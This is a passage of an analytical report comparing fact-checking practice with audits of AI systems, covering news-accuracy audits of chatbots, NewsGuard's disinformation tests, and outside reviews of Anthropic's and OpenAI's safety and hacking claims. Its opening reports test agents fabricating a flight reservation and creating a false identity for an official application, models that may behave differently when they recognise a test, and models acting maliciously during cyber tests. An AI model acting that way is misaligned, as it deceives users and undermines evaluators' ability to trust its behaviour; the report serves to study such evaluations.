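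OpenAI treats the result as reassuring but advises caution. GPT-5.5 did about equally well whether or not its reasoning showed suspicion that it was being tested, which suggests that the suspicion made little difference on this test. However, a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. The AAIMES Network says measuring such unspoken awareness is an unsolved research problem.

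Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. In the fraud exercise, an agent complied with a request to create a false identity and use it in an official application, while describing the task as a simulation. In the Singapore–Korea exercise, an agent that could not open a flight-booking site decided it was in a "demo/test environment", made up a reservation and began adding it to a calendar. Either agent might have acted differently if it had thought the consequences were real.

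Repeating a test would not expose a model that behaves differently when it recognises the test, because the model may recognise it and behave the same way every time. The results would then be consistent but would not show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

More realistic tests can help. The Singaporean and Korean institutes disguised web addresses and file paths that would have revealed the simulation, used widely available tools, and left irrelevant files for the agents to sort through. Agents rarely wrote that they were in a test, and did so only in the flight booking scenario, one of 12. Auditors also need access to a model's written reasoning so that they can report, alongside the score, how often it mentions being tested. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5.

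## Audits of AI assistants by journalists

Journalists have also used their own methods to audit AI systems, by judging chatbots' answers to questions about the news. These audits are the most direct evidence on whether the methods transfer, although giving a misleading answer about tariffs is a different kind of failure from helping someone build a weapon.

The largest audit of AI assistants by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and rated about 3,000 answers. Of the answers to questions that all the broadcasters asked, 45% had at least one "significant" issue.

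### How the broadcasters rated the answers

The organisers started with a long list of questions that people had typed into search engines. They kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have material to draw on. These ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". The organisers did not consider difficulty when choosing questions or try to trick the assistants. The headline figures exclude the local questions that some broadcasters added.

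In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of the assistants, starting a new chat each time. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. After refusals and technical failures, 2,709 answers to the shared questions remained.

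The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims;
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact;
- editorialisation, meaning value judgements that the assistant adds and readers might attribute to the broadcaster;
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would get a complete and fair picture.

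On each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor errors that "would not materially mislead the reader", and "significant issues" meant errors that "could" materially mislead the reader. The journalists received written and video briefings with examples of both. Like PolitiFact's editors, they judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

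Each broadcaster's project team then rechecked every "significant" rating, and the central team did a further check. The teams also checked that journalists had logged sourcing problems correctly, but the published procedure doesn't include a general recheck of the milder ratings. The procedure was therefore better at correcting ratings that were too harsh than at finding errors a journalist had missed.

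Only one person seems to have rated each answer. The EBU mentions consulting "the original evaluator" about doubtful ratings and reports no figure for inter-rater agreement. In an earlier, smaller study, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC measured agreement and described it as "moderate", but did not publish the figure or the number of answers involved.

The missing figure matters because the results varied between broadcasters. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, although everyone used the same 30 questions. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, sampling error is only about nine percentage points either way. The EBU thinks differences in the journalists' standards probably contributed to the variation, along with differences in language and the broadcasters' websites.

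Broadcasters working in the same language could have rated a sample of each other's answers, which could have helped to separate these causes. ARD, ZDF and SRF, for example, all worked in German.

### What the 45% combines

The table shows the percentage of answers with significant issues, calculated from the EBU's counts. The row for quotes covers only answers that contained quotes, and the row for editorialisation covers only answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's work.

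| Criterion | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Direct quotes | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Opinion and fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Editorialisation | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Any of these | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |

Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors but by far the highest overall rate of significant problems, because of its sourcing. Without Gemini, the combined rate would fall from 45% to about 34%. The 45% includes sourcing problems, so it is far higher than the share of answers that got the facts badly wrong.

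Gemini's score depends partly on the rules of the test. The EBU counted every answer without a direct link to a source as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. In 54% of its answers, Gemini also made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to its work. The EBU suspects that the instruction to use the broadcaster's sources may have encouraged these claims. People who ask a question without that instruction might see fewer of them.

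The rate also depends on where raters draw the line between "some" and "significant". Significant factual errors appeared in 17% of answers, and minor ones in another 31%. If slightly stricter journalists had moved a quarter of the minor cases into the higher category, the 17% would have become 25%. Across all the criteria, 81% of answers had at least some issue and 45% had a significant one, so a headline based on the same ratings could have used either figure.

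Audits by journalists find both clearly serious errors and errors that newsrooms might judge differently. In May 2025, ChatGPT said that Francis was still Pope, although he had died in April. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT said that a French politician lacked "experience", because the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". RTVE called the difference "a very relevant nuance", but another newsroom might have accepted the answer.

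An answer also counted towards the 45% if it failed on any one criterion, so adding a criterion could raise the rate but never lower it. The rate also depends on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. With only 30 questions, a different selection could have changed the result noticeably, however many answers the journalists rated.

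These effects make it hard to tell whether assistants are improving. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in its part of the second. But the first study used paid versions of three of the assistants, while the second used free versions. The first study's questions also called more for explanation than for single facts, while some of the second's were simple.

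The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. When the EBU called for rules on AI and news that July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which describe products built on older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The broadcasters' own interest

The broadcasters were judging companies that use their work, often without permission. In the same report, they ask for more control over that use, for prominent links to their articles, and for regulators to consider how easily people can find their content. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

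This interest is most likely to have affected the criteria that concern the broadcasters' reputation. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps" against climate change, because readers might attribute the opinion to NOS. A rater with no connection to NOS might have thought this trivial. The broadcasters' interest is much less likely to have affected factual judgments, such as whether Francis was alive in May 2025.

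The study had some safeguards. Hiding the assistants' names made it harder to favour one company, although Gemini's unusual sourcing may have given it away. Assistants lost no marks for using other publishers' articles, and the EBU published the number of ratings in each category. Lifting the blocks probably helped the assistants. After its first study, the BBC had itself suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations.

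### Sorting errors into types

Alongside the study, the broadcasters published the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It defines 38 ways an answer can fail and gives examples of most of them. "Inaccurate scope or generalization", for example, covers an answer in which ChatGPT gave the number of human bird flu cases in the UK as the total for the UK and Europe. "Hallucinated sources or links" covers web addresses that do not exist.

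Narrow definitions like these could make ratings more consistent, as narrow questions seem to do in AI safety tests. But the toolkit does not rank the failures by seriousness, and one answer can belong to several categories, so two people could still classify it differently.

An academic audit suggests that classifying errors is harder than spotting them. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories published the same day, in six languages. They also asked one day's questions without the answer options. Three LLM judges compared those replies with the correct answers and were unanimous on 94.7% of them (Fleiss' kappa 0.915). When three judges sorted the chatbots' errors into eight types, they were unanimous on only 54.5%.

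Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which looks much better than what the broadcasters found. The models were newer, but the test was also narrower, because each question had one right answer and chatbots lost no marks for poor sourcing or missing context.

Small changes to the question format greatly reduced the chatbots' accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. When they added a false detail to the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the chatbot.

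They also found no clear link between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. One version of Gemini cited sources least often but had the third-best accuracy. This fits the broadcasters' results for Gemini and is a good reason to report sourcing and accuracy separately.

### NewsGuard's tests with false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, keeps a catalogue of claims it knows to be false and regularly tests whether chatbots will repeat them. It licenses its data to technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need help with misinformation.

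NewsGuard tests chatbots on a false claim with three kinds of prompt. One imitates an innocent user asking about the claim, one imitates someone who already believes it and asks a leading question, and one imitates a "malign actor" who wants to spread it. NewsGuard then records whether the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). These percentages correspond to 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, which would be the total if each chatbot received three prompts per claim. Each chatbot would then have given only 45 answers.

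The 33% is a failure rate on difficult prompts, not the share of all chatbot answers that contain Russian disinformation. The test also used only false claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would have had a perfect score. Including some true claims would show whether a chatbot can tell true claims from false ones.

The Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objected that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to provoke falsehoods or presented them as facts. It said that NewsGuard had counted some cautious answers as disinformation, including answers that warned users a claim was unverified, and that it had refused to show journalists the prompts.

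NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots that way. That is a fair reason to include them, but readers cannot tell from a single figure for all three kinds of prompt how chatbots respond when someone simply asks whether a claim is true.

NewsGuard also expects later replications to give different results, because developers update their chatbots and new articles debunking the claims appear online. It is right, so nobody can check the original result by asking the questions again. NewsGuard says it gives researchers newer claims and prompts on request. Researchers could use these to test whether the weakness persists, but not to check whether NewsGuard scored the first 450 answers correctly. The contact it names for requests, McKenzie Sadeghi, now works at another company.

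NewsGuard publishes average results rather than individual chatbots' scores, on the grounds that the problem affects the whole industry. An average can hide large differences between assistants. In the broadcasters' study, the overall rate was 45%, but the four assistants' rates ranged from 30% to 76%, and none was close to 45%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), working in Britain and Switzerland, independently tested NewsGuard's finding. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they concluded that chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because reliable information on some topics is scarce, not because Russia has manipulated the chatbots. They describe their work as a preliminary audit with a narrow focus. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, gives the wording of prompts, including some labelled as NewsGuard's, so others can reuse them.

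The appendix counts references to websites in the Pravda network, whereas NewsGuard counts repetitions of false claims. A chatbot could repeat a claim without citing the network, so both sets of results can be right. Their explanations of why chatbots repeat the claims conflict, however. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network had spread, so its test could not show that the network was responsible. A better test would compare those claims with similar falsehoods that the network had not spread.

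### Panels of subject experts

The BBC's first study is the best-documented trial here that used subject experts. In December 2024 the BBC put 100 news questions to the same four assistants. It assigned each question to a journalist who specialised in the subject, and 45 journalists reviewed 362 answers. The published tables cover only 323 answers, and the BBC does not explain the difference.

Each journalist rated all four assistants' answers to a question, in random order and with the assistants' names hidden. A strict journalist would therefore have marked all four down, so the comparison between assistants is more trustworthy than the overall rate of 51%. Specialists could also catch errors that sound plausible, such as Gemini's claim that Britain's National Health Service advises smokers not to use vaping to quit, when the service recommends it.

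In many cases the journalist had written an article that the answer cited. Authors are well placed to notice a changed quote or an omitted qualification, but they may judge such changes more severely than a reader would.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots on politics and breaking news, relies on well-known experts and uses them to train LLM judges. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that people with public reputations are harder to pressure than anonymous raters. It also recommends mixing professions. On a disputed military strike, for example, a former policymaker might understand the official signals while an investigative reporter recognises weak sourcing.

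These are sensible ideas, but Forum AI's account doesn't give panel sizes, scoring rules or agreement figures. Experts are especially likely to disagree about contested political questions, so outsiders need those figures before they can rely on the panels or the judges the panels train.

### Which audits a stranger could rerun

| | EBU and BBC | BBC's first study | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Suzgun and colleagues |
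|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,709 | 362 | 450, judging by the percentages | 12,600 |
| Who scored them | Journalists | Specialist journalists | NewsGuard | Software, using an answer key |
| Agreement figure | None | "Moderate", with no number | None in its methodology FAQ | 0.915, for replies without answer options |
| What outsiders can get | Method, example questions and answers, counts of ratings | Method, example questions and answers, counts of ratings | Overall percentages, and newer prompts on request | Code, data and results |

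An outsider could fully rerun only the audit by Suzgun and colleagues. The chatbots would give different answers, because the models and the web have changed since February 2026. But an outsider could still use the released results to rescore the original answers and check the reported accuracy.

Another group of newsrooms could repeat the broadcasters' study with the published criteria and whichever questions the report includes. They would learn how current assistants perform by their own journalists' standards, but not whether the 45% figure was right. The broadcasters saved the text and source links of every answer. If they published these, a second team could rate the same answers without knowing the first ratings. Comparing the two sets of ratings would provide the measure of agreement between raters that the study lacks.

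## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety claims

Journalists can test a chatbot's knowledge of the news without help from the company that built it. A developer's claims about catastrophic risk are harder to check, because the developer runs most of the tests and keeps much of the evidence. In 2026, outside organisations examined such claims using a developer's confidential report, public evidence, and a test of their own.

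### METR's review of a claim about misalignment

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concluded that, as of July 15, the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had previously called this risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document.

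Anthropic's argument has eight numbered claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. Anthropic says that two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

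Several weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a model has hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence cuts those odds to a third. Four independent lines would reduce the probability to about 1%. If all four depend on one assumption, such as that models behave normally during tests, they may be worth little more than a single line, which would leave the probability near 25%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

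METR's reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They read Anthropic's internal version of the report and used no other evidence. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

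Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore got a more favorable impression than the reviewers did and had no way to correct it themselves.

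An editor rating Anthropic's claim on PolitiFact's scale could choose either Mostly True or False, which are three steps apart, while agreeing with everything in METR's review. Mostly True would reflect METR's best guess. False would also be defensible, because PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker and METR found the proof inadequate. A compromise rating of Half True would suggest that half of the claim was wrong, which is not what the reviewers found.

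A single rating would also leave out why METR agreed. If the risk was low because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the verdict may stop being true when Anthropic builds a stronger model. A verdict based on reliable safeguards might last longer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz conveyed at least the main split in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026): "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". That supports Brooks Jackson's argument that readers can learn more from a sentence than from a label.

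METR has reached mixed verdicts in other reviews too. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The August report covered the same subject, and METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

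### Anthropic's control over the reviews

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions changed before publication. After comments from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology. The power to veto or redact a review goes beyond a right of reply, because a politician who dislikes a fact-check cannot stop its publication. A veto also creates a selection problem, since readers never see the reviews a developer blocks.

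For its November work, METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data, but it could publish less of what it learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, though they can't check it.

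Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

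The October review, which came out a month after this criticism, is some evidence against the idea that METR merely approves what Anthropic writes. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the review doesn't show whether Anthropic would have allowed a verdict of "high risk" to be published. The reviewers knew Anthropic's rating before they formed their own, much as PolitiFact's editors see the reporter's proposed rating. Giving a second team the same evidence with the word "low" removed would better test whether the evidence leads to that rating.

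### Epoch AI's review of claims about hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence.

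Epoch AI first quoted the claim that AI models had become good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses and that Mythos Preview was "a leap in these cyber skills". It then split the claim in two, because finding an unknown weakness and exploiting a known one are different abilities, and the model could have made a leap in only one of them.

To assess exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement.

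The review also explained why others had found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview that performed close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version. Others had relied on tests in which both models scored near the maximum. As with many mismatched fact-checks of similar claims, part of the apparent disagreement came from people judging different things.

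The evidence on finding weaknesses was less direct, because no public test was hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws in a search on that scale.

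Curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, was a useful comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding weaknesses in practice. It thought the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The evidence for fewer false alarms is fairly thin, since it comes largely from users' comments, and four of the model's five findings in curl were wrong.

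Epoch AI explains in an appendix how it built the index. It read some scores off published charts and took others from developers' system cards. It could not confirm the details of one company's private test. For another test, whose creators privately estimated that only 60–70% of the tasks were solvable, Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. It checked that any maximum of 50% or more would have given similar results.

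The tests also had different rules for success. Some counted only a model's first attempt, while one of Anthropic's allowed eight. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts would score 20% under the first rule and 83% under the second. This makes raw scores hard to compare between tests, though it matters less when every model takes a test under the same rule.

Incomplete reporting by one evaluator can also limit another's work. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed one of its simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed each time. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because the institute had not published the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed.

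In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute had already called the model "a step up" from earlier ones. Epoch AI's similar conclusion is not fully independent confirmation, because the index includes other tests by the institute.

Of the three case studies, Epoch AI's most resembles an ordinary fact-check. It has an exact quotation, named sources, a separate verdict for each part of the claim, and an explanation of what the evidence cannot settle. However, it includes no comment from Anthropic, although IFCN's code calls for contacting the speaker where possible. Anthropic might have been able to say how many flaws older models would have found for the same money.

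### The UK test of two OpenAI models

The UK's AI Security Institute asked whether an AI model could break into a well-protected company network without human help, rather than starting from a developer's claim. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for a simulated network called Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building and securing the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

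GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Reporting the unfinished run lets readers decide how to count it. If they count it as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's success rate is still 92%.

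Twelve successes in 12 independent runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The institute did all the runs on one network design, so they give little information about how often the model would succeed against other companies' defences.

The test conditions made the task easier than hacking a real company with the public model would be. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the model more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute disclosed all of this and stated that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), by the news site Thesis9, answered "Yes, in a test setting" and listed the same conditions.

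Readers can't judge how much an error mattered from its disclosure alone. If all three models had the same extra access, that access can't explain why the newer ones succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but it could still have made the test easier for all of them. The most direct way to measure its effect is to repeat some runs without it.

Earlier in the year, the institute had also admitted to problems with its cybersecurity tests, after models behaved maliciously during them. It said its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", CyberScoop reported. Fact-checkers' correction rules are similarly meant to ensure that they admit their mistakes.

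The headline of Constantin's news article is accurate but selective. It gives the time as five hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the article itself gives both medians.

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had already accepted this unwelcome conclusion, so it had little to dispute. But the institute used a threshold that OpenAI had written. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before OpenAI launched the model with that rating, so OpenAI may have known the results when it chose the rating. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be.

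The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Even the people who built the test had overestimated how hard it would be for the newest models, which is a reason for caution about any expert's estimate of what a future model won't be able to do.

### METR's finding as a fact-check entry

The next table presents METR's October finding as a fact-check, for illustration. METR did not publish the table or use these rating labels. The possible ratings are Probably Correct, Unclear or Probably Wrong for the conclusion, and Adequate, Partial or Inadequate for its support.

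| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low |
| Source | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
| Scope and date | Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and one it calls "Model 2"; catastrophic harm only |
| Public evidence | The public version of the report |
| Withheld evidence | Parts of the internal version, including examples that cast doubt on Anthropic's monitoring |
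| Evidence not used | Anything outside the internal report |
| Rating of the conclusion | Probably Correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Rating of the support | Inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| Confidence | A best guess, with no confidence that the report's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Developer's reply | Anthropic commented before publication; METR made minor changes but did not alter its conclusions |
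| History of the claim | Anthropic's previous rating was "very low" |
| Correction history | First version, October 20, 2026 |
| Check again | When Anthropic starts using a more capable model |

The entry puts METR's agreement and its criticism on separate lines, so anyone who quotes "Probably Correct" as praise for the argument has to leave out the line below it. If METR filled in the same fields for every review, readers could see whether support for Anthropic's claims was improving even when the risk rating stayed at "low". The last field is included because METR's reason for agreeing may not apply to later models.

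METR already does some of this. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence under separate headings. In May, METR (2026) published the original and an updated version of its review of the February report, with an appendix explaining the differences. That record is more informative than a note that an article has changed.

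But the short form leaves out much of the reasoning. METR's phrase "far from adequate" was about ruling out misalignment, which is only part of Anthropic's case. An editor who considered the whole case might choose Partial, because METR accepted that limited abilities kept the risk low. Rating each of Anthropic's eight claims separately would show where the argument was weak, but few readers in a hurry would study all 16 ratings.

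The entry also carries over the vague word "low". Two reviewers could agree that a risk is "low" when one means a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and the other means one in a million. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A pair of ratings could make the verdict look more exact than the evidence allows, as critics have said of Pinocchios.

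The final table compares the three reports with common fact-checking procedures. All three state important limits on their findings, but none uses a rating scale of its own.

| Procedure | Jurkovic and colleagues | Epoch AI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the exact claim | Present | Present, and split into two parts | Partly present: the institute posed its own question, then compared the answer with OpenAI's rating |
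| Use more than one source | Absent: Anthropic's internal report only | Present: tests, vulnerability records and users' accounts | Partly present: repeated runs, but on one network |
| Let readers check the evidence | Partly present: some examples are not public | Partly present: mostly public, with some private correspondence | Partly present: a technical paper is public, but the versions without safeguards are not |
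| Use a defined rating scale | Absent: verdict in prose | Absent: verdict in prose | Partly present: OpenAI's "Critical" threshold |
| State the limits of the verdict | Present | Present | Present |
| Have others review the work | Partly present: three authors, with comments from Anthropic | Partly present: three people gave feedback | Partly present: a government agency reviewed the network's design |
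| Let the developer reply | Present, with a power of veto that fact-checkers do not give | Absent: no comment from Anthropic | Partly present: OpenAI's own rating, but not a reply to the findings |
| Disclose errors and changes | Present: changes after Anthropic's comments | Partly present: adjustments to the data, but no record of changes to the article | Present: the setup error and the unfinished run |
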